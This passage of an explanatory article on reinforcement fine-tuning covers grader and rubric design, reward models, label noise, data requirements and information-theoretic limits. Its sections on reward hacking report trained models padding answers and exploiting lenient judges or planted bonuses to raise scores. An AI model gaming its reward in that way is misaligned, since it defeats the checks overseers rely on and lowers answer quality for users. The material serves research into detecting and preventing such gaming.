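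For agents, which act by calling software tools, the grader can inspect the calls. OpenAI's example gives half the score for calling the right function and half for passing the right arguments. An exact match on the arguments is often too strict, since it rejects "1" where the reference has "1.0". In a 2026 practice guide, Microsoft warns of the opposite error, accepting a call that fits the expected pattern but does the wrong thing. It suggests scoring critical intermediate steps too, such as looking up a record before changing it. It generally advises using the simplest grader that works. Code is cheaper and more reproducible than a language model, so a language model is worth using only where code can't judge the answer.

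### Scoring a security question

The Copernicus grader adds half the label score to half the explanation score. One training question in OpenAI's guide asks whether the company has had third-party security audits or penetration tests in the last 12 months. The company's policy mentions compliance with SOC 2 and GDPR but no audits or tests, so the correct label is "needs review". The table applies the guide's marking scale to four invented answers.

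| Label given | Explanation given | Label score | Explanation score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs review | The policy mentions SOC 2 and GDPR but no audits or penetration tests. | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Needs review | The policy mentions SOC 2 and GDPR but no audits or penetration tests. | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| needs review | The policy records a penetration test in March. | 1 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| yes | Copernicus complies with SOC 2, so outside auditors must have tested it. | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

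The grader deducts as much for a capital letter in a label as for an invented penetration test. The guide's output format accepts any text as a label, and restricting it to the three permitted labels would prevent capitalization errors.

The prompt for GPT-4o contains the policy, the reference explanation and the model's explanation, but not the customer's question or the model's label. An answer that says "yes" and then correctly explains that the policy mentions no audits would therefore get 0.50, even though it contradicts itself.

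Multiplying the two scores would give the invented test a score of zero. But every answer with the wrong label would also score zero, however good its explanation. In more groups, all the answers would then have the same score, and the model would learn nothing from them.

### Design rules

GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of attempts, and coarse scores hide differences. This is the main argument for partial credit, which OpenAI recommends in the form of a smooth score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary language-model judges gave two different attempts the same score 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The paper instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8 would normally output 7, but the weighted average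 is 7.4. The judge picked the successful attempt out of a pair 73.1% of the time with one score token and 77.5% of the time with twenty. The benefit for training was small, at least in mathematics, where GRPO on MATH became about 1.1 times as sample-efficient.

A smooth score also has to measure the right thing. In the medical example, the text-similarity grader produced a wide spread of scores, but the reward stagnated during training.

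Answers to tasks should be hard to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will have at least one correct answer in 90% of groups of eight answers. The update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. This effect averages out over many prompts, but it adds noise. OpenAI suggests adding more options or asking for a short written answer.

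Labels should be balanced so that a model gains less by always giving the same answer. Four of the six sample records in the Copernicus guide have the label "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would get two thirds of the label marks without reading the policy. The developer can add examples of the rare labels or give them more weight.

Experts should agree on the answers. If two specialists label a fifth of the cases differently, a model that matches one specialist exactly will score only 80% against the other's labels. Training on a mixture of their labels rewards the model for guessing which specialist labelled each case. OpenAI advises rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task until the experts agree.

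Developers should test the grader before training. They can have experts rank a set of good and bad answers, then check that the grader ranks them in the same order. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models' judgments on medical grading criteria with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 83%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 62%. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors gave credit where none was due. Such errors are more dangerous than withholding deserved credit, because training makes the answers that receive credit more common.

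### Rubrics for tasks without one right answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended RFT to open-ended questions by giving each prompt its own checklist. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, usually with a reference answer to hand. A judge decides which of them a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

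where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion, such as matching the known answer, this is ordinary RLVR.

One of the paper's prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is only about 150 mEq because correcting the condition too fast is dangerous. The table below uses the paper's criteria and weights to score two invented answers, one that gives the safe dose and the reason for it in a sentence, and another that works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq.

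| Criterion | Weight | Short safe answer | Full dose, strict judge | Full dose, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes/no: no | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | yes | no | no |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 0.7 | yes | no | no |
| Shows the steps, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | no | yes | yes |
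| Notes severe acidosis that calls for caution | 0.3 | no | no | yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | no | no |
| **Score** | | **0.49** | **0.32** | **0.51** |

The lenient judge gives credit for two criteria after checking only half of each, which is enough to rank the dangerous answer above the safe one.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of its prompts and held out 1,000 others. SFT on expert answers reached 20.4%. RFT reached 23.9% when the judge gave each response a mark from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the judge was also given a reference answer. RFT with the physicians' rubrics reached 34.8%. Rubrics written by a language model did about as well (35.9%) when that model was given a reference answer, and worse (32.0%)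 when it was not.

In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and judged the HealthBench results, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's leniency would have scored well. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that is less vulnerable to this problem, training with the best rubric method beat training with a plain 1-to-10 score by 7% in relative terms, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was real.

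Rubrics can also work alongside exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training that combined verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones, and worked better than training with either alone.

### Graders compared with reward models

A reward model learns from people's choices, so it can pick up qualities that nobody has put into words, such as tact. A grader measures only what somebody has specified, but the developer can read the specification and correct it.

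| | Code with reference answers or tests | Language model with a rubric | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can measure | Results that a program can check | Written criteria, including ones about meaning | Overall preference |
| Typical errors | Rejects correct answers in an unusual form; misses what the tests omit | Credits vague or partial answers | Favours length, formatting and annotators' other biases |
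| Effect of long training | Stays reliable if references are right and tests thorough | Score and quality can diverge | Score and quality can diverge |
| How to correct it | Edit the code or the reference | Rewrite the rubric or change the judge | Collect more comparisons and retrain |

The divergence has a simple explanation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

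$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training raises the sum by whatever route is easiest. Early on, this is often to write better answers. Once the easy improvements have run out, the remaining route may be to increase $B$.

Research on RLHF showed this pattern before rubric rewards became common. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Gao and colleagues, in which quality, as measured by a separate, more trusted reward model, rose and then fell as training continued. An exact check leaves less room for this, though a model can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

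### Reward hacking in training runs

In OpenAI's medical example, a model learned to exploit its grader. The company trained o4-mini on 100 cases and told it to answer in exactly one phrase. After the text similarity grader failed, OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader, with a rubric that gave 0.15 points for identical wording, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the same disease family and 0.15 for overlapping terms. Scores sometimes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the model had learned to pad its answers. When the reference answer was "aspirin", it added a dose, a form and a second drug. Because the rubric added the points together, longer answers had more chances to earn them.

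OpenAI then added worked examples to the grader's prompt and rewrote it so that the grader picked a single level of clinical similarity, worth 90% of the score. The new fine-tuned model averaged 0.72 on 100 test cases, against 0.67 for the original o4-mini. This is weak evidence of better medical judgement, because the same grader had supplied the training rewards, no doctor checked the results, and the old text-based score hardly improved. Some padding remained, and the model used about 1,820 reasoning tokens per answer instead of 424.

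Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking by planting a known flaw in the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a judge's rubric scores and added a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Hacking started earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, probably because training for good answers also reinforced the feature. In the other two settings, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover. Clean training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

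Yang and colleagues found similar damage without planting anything. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, also graded its answers on a harder set of HealthBench prompts. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a second run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A judge that was only lenient by a fixed amount could not produce this divergence.

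These runs don't show whether the judge or the rubric was at fault, but Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. In 36% of the rejected cases, the judge had credited an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example.

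A rubric can fail even when the judge applies it well. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, so adding material could raise the score even if some of it was wrong.

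Each setting had only one training run, and all the final judges were language models. Still, the results cast doubt on how much of the improvement in *Rubrics as Rewards* would remain under a stricter evaluation, since that work used the same weak judge and a similar model.

### How well the remedies work

Using a better judge during training helps considerably. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, separate judges without a rubric rated the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge 2.26 points below the original on medical prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the decline was only 0.95 points. On science prompts, it shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. The obstacle is cost, because a run needs a judgement for every sampled answer, and the stronger judge that Yang and colleagues used costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

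Developers can instead use the expensive judge only at intervals and stop training when its score peaks. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, sampled some answers, and measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to write the way the rubric describes. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models' score peaked. The reward from GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, was still at or near its maximum when training ended.

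Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit. Their method, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. All answers to the same prompt face the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science prompts. However, the science run without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it at the right time would have helped more than dropout did.

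Rubrics could also penalize errors more heavily, but good negative criteria are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model may not anticipate the mistakes that matter. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubric defects before training, which would complement dropout.

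Reading the answers is still necessary even with these measures. OpenAI also recommends comparing the grader's scores with expert evaluations, because a gap between the two suggests reward hacking. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists unusual correlations between criteria as another warning sign.

### When the reference answers are wrong

Even a grader that compares answers to the reference perfectly can give wrong scores if the reference is wrong. In OpenAI's medical example, the fine-tuned model and the larger model o3 sometimes both scored zero on the same case, so the company suspected errors in the reference labels.

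Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute two earlier results. Lv and colleagues reported that models still learned well when up to 40% of the rewards were flipped at random. Shao and colleagues found that training on entirely incorrect labels produced scores within 5% of those from training on correct labels on MATH-500, a mathematics test.

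Tolerance of random flips is unsurprising. If a grader flips each right-or-wrong score $g$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected score is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,(1-g) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,g.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ drops out of the average gradient, as any baseline does, leaving the true score multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, or 0.2 when 40% of scores are flipped. Learning becomes noisier but still moves in the right direction on average. With a wrong reference answer, however, the grader rewards the same mistake every time and never rewards the correct answer. Zhu and Kang argue that this kind of consistent error is the realistic case, since most graders in RLVR are deterministic.

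Zhu and Kang object that many of the labels Shao and colleagues treated as "incorrect" were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the original checker had failed to recognize equivalent forms of the answer. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset for these reasons and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0% lower than with clean data and about the same as when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training on randomly chosen labels gave even lower accuracy, below the model's starting level.

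The loss was much smaller at lower error rates, about 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong. But real datasets can contain far more errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones. Algorithms designed to cope with noise didn't make up for the errors. In mathematics with half the labels wrong, five variants of GRPO scored 3.1% to 7.3% lower than plain GRPO trained on clean data. For a developer with a few hundred examples, checking the labels is therefore likely to help more than changing the algorithm.

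### Checking a grader as the model improves

Some developers also retrain or replace their graders as the model changes. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a natural way of deciding when to do this can fail because the model has improved.

Suppose that success in the Copernicus task requires both a sound explanation and the right label. A developer audits the explanation grader by comparing its scores on fresh answers with overall success. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Let $q$ be the share of failures that have a sound explanation but the wrong label. A perfect explanation grader always ranks a success above an answer with a bad explanation, but it can only tie on the rest, so

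$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot\tfrac12 = 1-\tfrac{q}{2}.$$

As the model learns to write sound explanations, most of the remaining failures come from wrong labels. If $q$ rises from 16% to 96%, even a perfect grader's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

On GSM8K, Cieślak and Łubiński found that training raised the share of fully successful answers from 30% to 65%, while the AUC of a component that checked the answer's format fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The component was still 99.5% accurate when tested directly on badly formatted answers. They trained with DPO, but the drop in AUC depends only on the mix of failures, so the result also applies to RFT.

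The audit can also rank a worse grader higher. In a dataset of comments labelled for emotion, success required the absence of both annoyance and gratitude. A detector for the absence of annoyance had an AUC of 0.68 on that task but 0.44 in the audit. A version that also used signs of the absence of gratitude was worse at detecting the absence of annoyance (0.57) but did better in the audit (0.68). In a further study on ECG data, retraining a component on new answers and their overall outcomes made it less accurate on answers from other sources and led to more violations of the constraint it was meant to enforce.

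Keeping examples of the component's own failures in the retraining data prevented this damage. For the explanation grader, that would mean saving bad explanations early in the run, while the model still produces them, and testing every new version of the grader on them.

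## Data requirements, and how much one example can teach in theory

A developer with a working grader still needs training examples, but providers say that RFT needs fewer of them than SFT does. In the Microsoft announcement *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*, Muralidharan (2025) puts the requirement at tens to hundreds of examples for RFT and thousands for SFT, on the grounds that RFT can "pull more signal from a single example". These counts mean little without knowing what a training record contains, because an example is a different thing in each method.

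### One question, three training records

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. AWS's *RFT*, the documentation for Amazon's version of the method, uses this problem as a sample record. The table compares that record with invented records for the other two methods.

| Method | What the record holds besides the question | What a person does |
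|---|---|---|
| SFT | "In May she sold 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips. In total she sold 48 + 24 = 72." | Writes a full answer |
| Preference training | Preferred: "She sold 24 in May, which makes 72." Rejected: "Half of 48 is 24, so she sold 24." | Reads two answers and picks one |
| RFT | "72" | Notes the result, and supplies one grader for the whole dataset |

Only the SFT record is meant to show the model how to solve the problem. In the preference record, language models usually write both answers and an annotator only chooses between them. As Lambert points out in his textbook, both answers may be wrong, and a model can still learn from the pair if the annotator correctly picks the better one.

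A comparison also doesn't show why people preferred one answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources. This pair is equally good evidence that people want the right name and that they want the advice. A reward model needs many more pairs to distinguish between these two explanations.

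RFT saves labelling work only where a good demonstration would be much longer than the result, as when a person can write "72" instead of a worked solution. Microsoft illustrates its SFT and RFT formats with the question "What is the capital of France?". The SFT record has "Paris" as the model's reply, and the RFT record has "Paris" in a separate field that only the grader reads, so the human work is the same. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses question-and-answer pairs in both ways, as SFT targets without any reasoning and as references for scoring answers that the model reaches by reasoning.

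### Whether RFT needs labelled data

RFT usually requires labelled data but not demonstrations, though people sometimes describe it as learning without labelled data. AWS requires a reference in every record, even when a second language model does the grading. The Copernicus records contain both a label and an explanation. A developer also needs references for the validation examples, and experts have to mark some answers by hand to test the grader.

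Rubrics are also labels, and they can be long. The rubric for the bicarbonate question in *Rubrics as Rewards* had seven weighted criteria, which would take a doctor longer to write than the two-sentence answer they describe. A language model can draft rubrics, but it writes better ones when given a reference answer.

Some prompts are exceptions because they contain their own test. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letters without a reference poem, although it can't tell whether the poem is good. In a more serious case, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) scored a model's code with the verifier for Dafny, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program meets a written specification. This requires no reference program,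 but someone has to get the specification right. According to the paper, its reward curve measures success with the verifier and "not necessarily semantic progress on the original tasks".

The "no labels" description fits the last stage of RLHF better than it fits most RFT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI ran the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A reward model, which OpenAI had already trained on human labels, scored the answers.

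### How much data the methods have used

InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, and its reward model was trained on 33,000. For each reward model prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the whole set between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Comparisons from the same prompt are correlated because each answer appears in several pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

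A year later, Meta collected far more comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 from the company's own annotators, or 2.9 million including public datasets. The reward models were still improving when collection ended. By contrast, Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, after a check of 180 examples suggested that the model's answers were often as good as human-written ones. Interconnects estimated that the preference data would cost about $25 million at market rates, which is roughly $18 per comparison.

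Recent public datasets are smaller and more carefully built. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 pairs from over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The team kept the three closest judgements and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. The 40,476 labels are therefore based on over 120,000 judgements. *RightDiff* (2026) assembled about 109,000 pairs from several public sources, including HelpSteer3, but used only 50,000 for SFT of its reward model and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. The 5,000 were borderline pairs, which the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

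More comparisons don't always make a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared popular preference datasets on seven benchmarks. A reward model trained on about 100,000 votes from Arena, a public site where users compare models, averaged 61.7, while one trained on about 55,000 Arena votes averaged 62.5.

RFT can start with far fewer examples. Muralidharan says customers can begin with 100 samples, and Microsoft's later guide suggests 10 to 100. In the guide, these small runs are for checking that the grader and training setup work before a larger run. OpenAI's medical example, however, used just 100 training cases. Research runs are usually larger. *TUDUM*, a Turkish reasoning project, used 2,339 questions after filtering, *Rubrics as Rewards* used about 3,500 medical prompts, and *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts. Some experiments with only a handful of prompts have also worked.

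### Why preference training needs more

Part of the gap comes from the range of tasks the data must cover, not from the learning method. Llama 2's reward models had to judge answers to almost any request, including dangerous ones, while a customer's RFT job covers a single task. Preference datasets can also be much smaller when they cover one kind of task. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested automated judges on 6,858 choices users made between pairs of websites built by AI models, and publicly released 6,390 of them.

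Disagreement between people accounts for some of the rest. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose that all pairs are equally hard to judge and that a labeller picks the majority's favourite with probability $q$. Two labellers agree if both pick it or both miss it, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.84$. A single judgement would then miss the majority's favourite about one time in six. A vote of three labellers would miss it about 7% of the time, which is one reason for paying several people to judge the same pair. Real pairs vary a lot, and close ones are the hardest to learn from. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs in which they found one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those in which they saw hardly any difference.

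Preference data also becomes outdated as the model changes. As Llama 2 improved, its answers looked less like those the reward model had learned from, so Meta collected new comparisons every week using its latest models. Lambert describes the same need in current practice and puts the price of a smaller contract, typically delivered over six weeks, at about $500,000. An exact check doesn't become outdated in this way, because a correct answer such as "72" stays correct however the model's style changes.

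With RFT, the developer supplies the scoring rule from the start, so the difficulty is getting the model to produce answers that score well. If the model rarely succeeds, adding more labeled problems that are equally hard often doesn't help. The model needs easier problems, partial credit or some SFT first.

### Three meanings of sample efficiency

People who call RFT "sample-efficient" often don't say what they count as a sample. It can be a labelled example, which takes human time to produce, or an answer sampled from the model, which takes computing time. A buyer may instead care only about the improvement per dollar or per unit of compute.

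The number of answers scored can be far larger than the number of training problems. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained on GSM8K with four answers per problem and three passes through the data, so they used each label to score 12 answers. They also trained on 8,523 harder problems with eight answers each. In the Dafny work, training took about 13.3 passes with eight answers per prompt and an estimated 199,662 calls to the verifier, which implies about 1,900 prompts if each answer took one call.

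| Run | Labelled prompts | Answers per prompt over the run | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny verification | about 1,900 | 106 | 200,000 |
| Morris and colleagues, GSM8K | 7,500 | 12 | 90,000 |
| Morris and colleagues, harder problems | 8,523 | 24 | 205,000 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, MATH | about 10,000 | 32 | 320,000 |

The Dafny run had the fewest prompts but generated more than twice as many answers as the GSM8K run. By the first measure it looks economical and by the second it doesn't. (The tasks differ, so the table can't show which run learned more efficiently.)

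Counting training steps is even more misleading, because one step can use hundreds of answers. In OpenAI's sample log, one step used about 500 answers and 1.7 million reasoning tokens, so ten such steps would take about 5,000 answers. Yet the blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls reinforcement learning vastly more sample-efficient than pretraining because it often brings strong gains in as few as ten steps.

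For money, a simple formula for the cost of an RFT dataset is

$$C = F + N\,(c_{\text{ref}} + m\,c_{\text{ans}}),$$

where $F$ is the cost of building the grader, $N$ the number of prompts, $c_{\text{ref}}$ the cost of a reference, $m$ the number of answers sampled per prompt over the run, and $c_{\text{ans}}$ the cost of generating, grading and training on one answer. Suppose that a lawyer charges $40 to write out a full analysis and $5 to note the conclusion, and that the model answers each question 100 times at two cents an answer. An RFT example then costs $7. Over 100 examples RFT saves $3,300 compared with demonstrations, before subtracting the cost of the grader and ignoring the small cost of running SFT. For school mathematics, where worked solutions already exist, RFT is the more expensive method per example even with a free grader.

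### How many bits a score carries

The theoretical case against RFT starts from the amount of information in a score. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is what a person learns from a fair coin toss. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, a pass/fail score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most one, and it is much less when the result is easy to predict.

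| Success rate | Bits per answer | Answers needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 12 |

Every token in a demonstration carries information. The total is $-\log_2 \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the SFT loss in bits. If a worked solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 50%, the solution carries 200 bits. At a 1% success rate, it would take pass/fail scores on about 2,500 sampled answers to provide the same amount of information.

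Thinking Machines Lab made this argument to explain why small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning. It estimated that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning when answers are thousands of tokens long. By its count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* applies similar reasoning to compute. It uses rough figures for GPT-4's size and training data to calculate that the model had about 3 bits of parameter storage per pretraining token. By comparison, a pass/fail score for a 10,000-token answer supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token.

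In some tasks the argument is exactly right. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, tested it by training small models to memorize a random number between 1 and $N$. A model that is given the number needs one example, while a model that is told only whether each guess is right needs about 500 guesses on average for $N = 1{,}000$, even if it tries the numbers in order. The post reports that 60 training runs fitted the theory. A company that wants a model to memorize its product codes has a similar problem, and should use SFT or let the model look the codes up.

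The one-bit limit applies to pass/fail scores, and other graders can give more information. A rubric with five levels can carry up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs* studies a finer score. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that it would then give the reference answer. Suppose this probability is 0.1% after one line of reasoning and 1% after another. A pass/fail check would almost always give both a zero, but the log-probability rewards differ by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Using the plain probability as the reward would lose most of this benefit, since the two rewards would differ by only 0.009.

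Researchers have offered three explanations for how a model could learn more from RFT than from SFT on the same examples, even though scores carry so little information.

### Most of a demonstration may be irrelevant

Only a few of the 200 bits in a worked solution may concern how to solve the problem. The rest describe wording, layout and the order of harmless steps. SFT doesn't separate the useful bits from the others, so the model learns them all. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reinforcement learning supplies only a few bits, but that these concern the right objective, unlike the many bits SFT supplies.

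The policy gradient shows how the irrelevant parts drop out. Suppose that the model starts half of its answers with "First" and half with "Let's", and that the opening has no effect on whether the answer is correct. Let $u$ be the opening, $g$ the score and $b$ the average score. Because the score and the opening are independent, the average update to the probability of the opening is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[g-b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

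In a small batch, one opening will earn more points than the other by luck, but this evens out as the model keeps sampling. A single SFT demonstration that begins with "Let's" always makes "Let's" more likely. A large and varied set of demonstrations would average out such quirks, but the model would still move towards the habits their writers shared.

Morris and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea. If SFT has to store irrelevant detail along with the useful part, it should suffer more when the trainable part of the model is tiny. They built an adapter, TinyLoRA, that changes a weight matrix as follows:

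$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of the existing matrix, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Since many layers can share the same $v_i$, the whole adapter can have as few as one trainable number.

With GRPO, training just 13 parameters raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. Each parameter takes 16 bits, so whatever the 13-parameter adapter learned from 90,000 scored answers fit in 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

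The experiment gives good evidence that RFT can work through very small changes to a model, but the size of the gain needs careful interpretation. The paper's results for the harder training problems include a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model before training, taken from earlier work with a different setup. Much of the rise from 76% may therefore have come from learning the expected answer format. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training all the parameters, but there is no SFT comparison for those runs. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed more trained parameters to do as well. The experiment limited the size of the adapter, not the number of examples, so it doesn't show that RFT would need fewer problems than SFT when both have plenty of parameters.

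The blog essay also supports its argument with the observation that repeated SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning. The results of Xie and colleagues seem to weaken this support, since most of their gain on GSM8K came from reinforcing correct answers with a raw score of 1 or 0, which is close to that kind of SFT. The argument's main limit, which the essay acknowledges, is that a few well-aimed bits are enough only if the model can already almost do the task, so they couldn't teach it a language from scratch.

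### One label can score many answers

An SFT run can reuse a demonstration only by showing the model the same text again. InstructGPT's SFT stage made 16 passes through its demonstrations. The model began to overfit after the first pass, getting worse at predicting unseen demonstrations, although people still preferred the results of longer training. In RFT, the grader can use the reference "72" to score a new answer every time, including answers with mistakes that no demonstration would contain. AWS's settings allow up to 32 answers per prompt and up to 100 passes, so one label can be used to score up to 3,200 answers.

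This doesn't create new information about the task. If the answer to the clip problem is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, the reference holds $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, and no number of comparisons with it can reveal more. After the first correct answer, anyone who can see the scores knows that the reference is 72 and could work out all later scores without the grader.

Training can still help, even though an ideal observer would learn nothing new from the later scores. A language model may be able to halve 48 and still forget to add the two months together in six answers out of ten. Each scored answer strengthens the lines of reasoning that reach 72 relative to those that don't. More computing time can therefore improve the model without new labels, a benefit that counting bits misses because information theory doesn't account for computing time.

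Reusing training examples has limits. Late in the Dafny run, the reward on training prompts kept rising while the validation results fell behind, a sign of overfitting. Reuse also depends on variety in the model's answers. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the errors left after SFT were mostly identical from one sample to the next, which probably left GRPO little to learn from.

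### Checking may be easier to learn than producing

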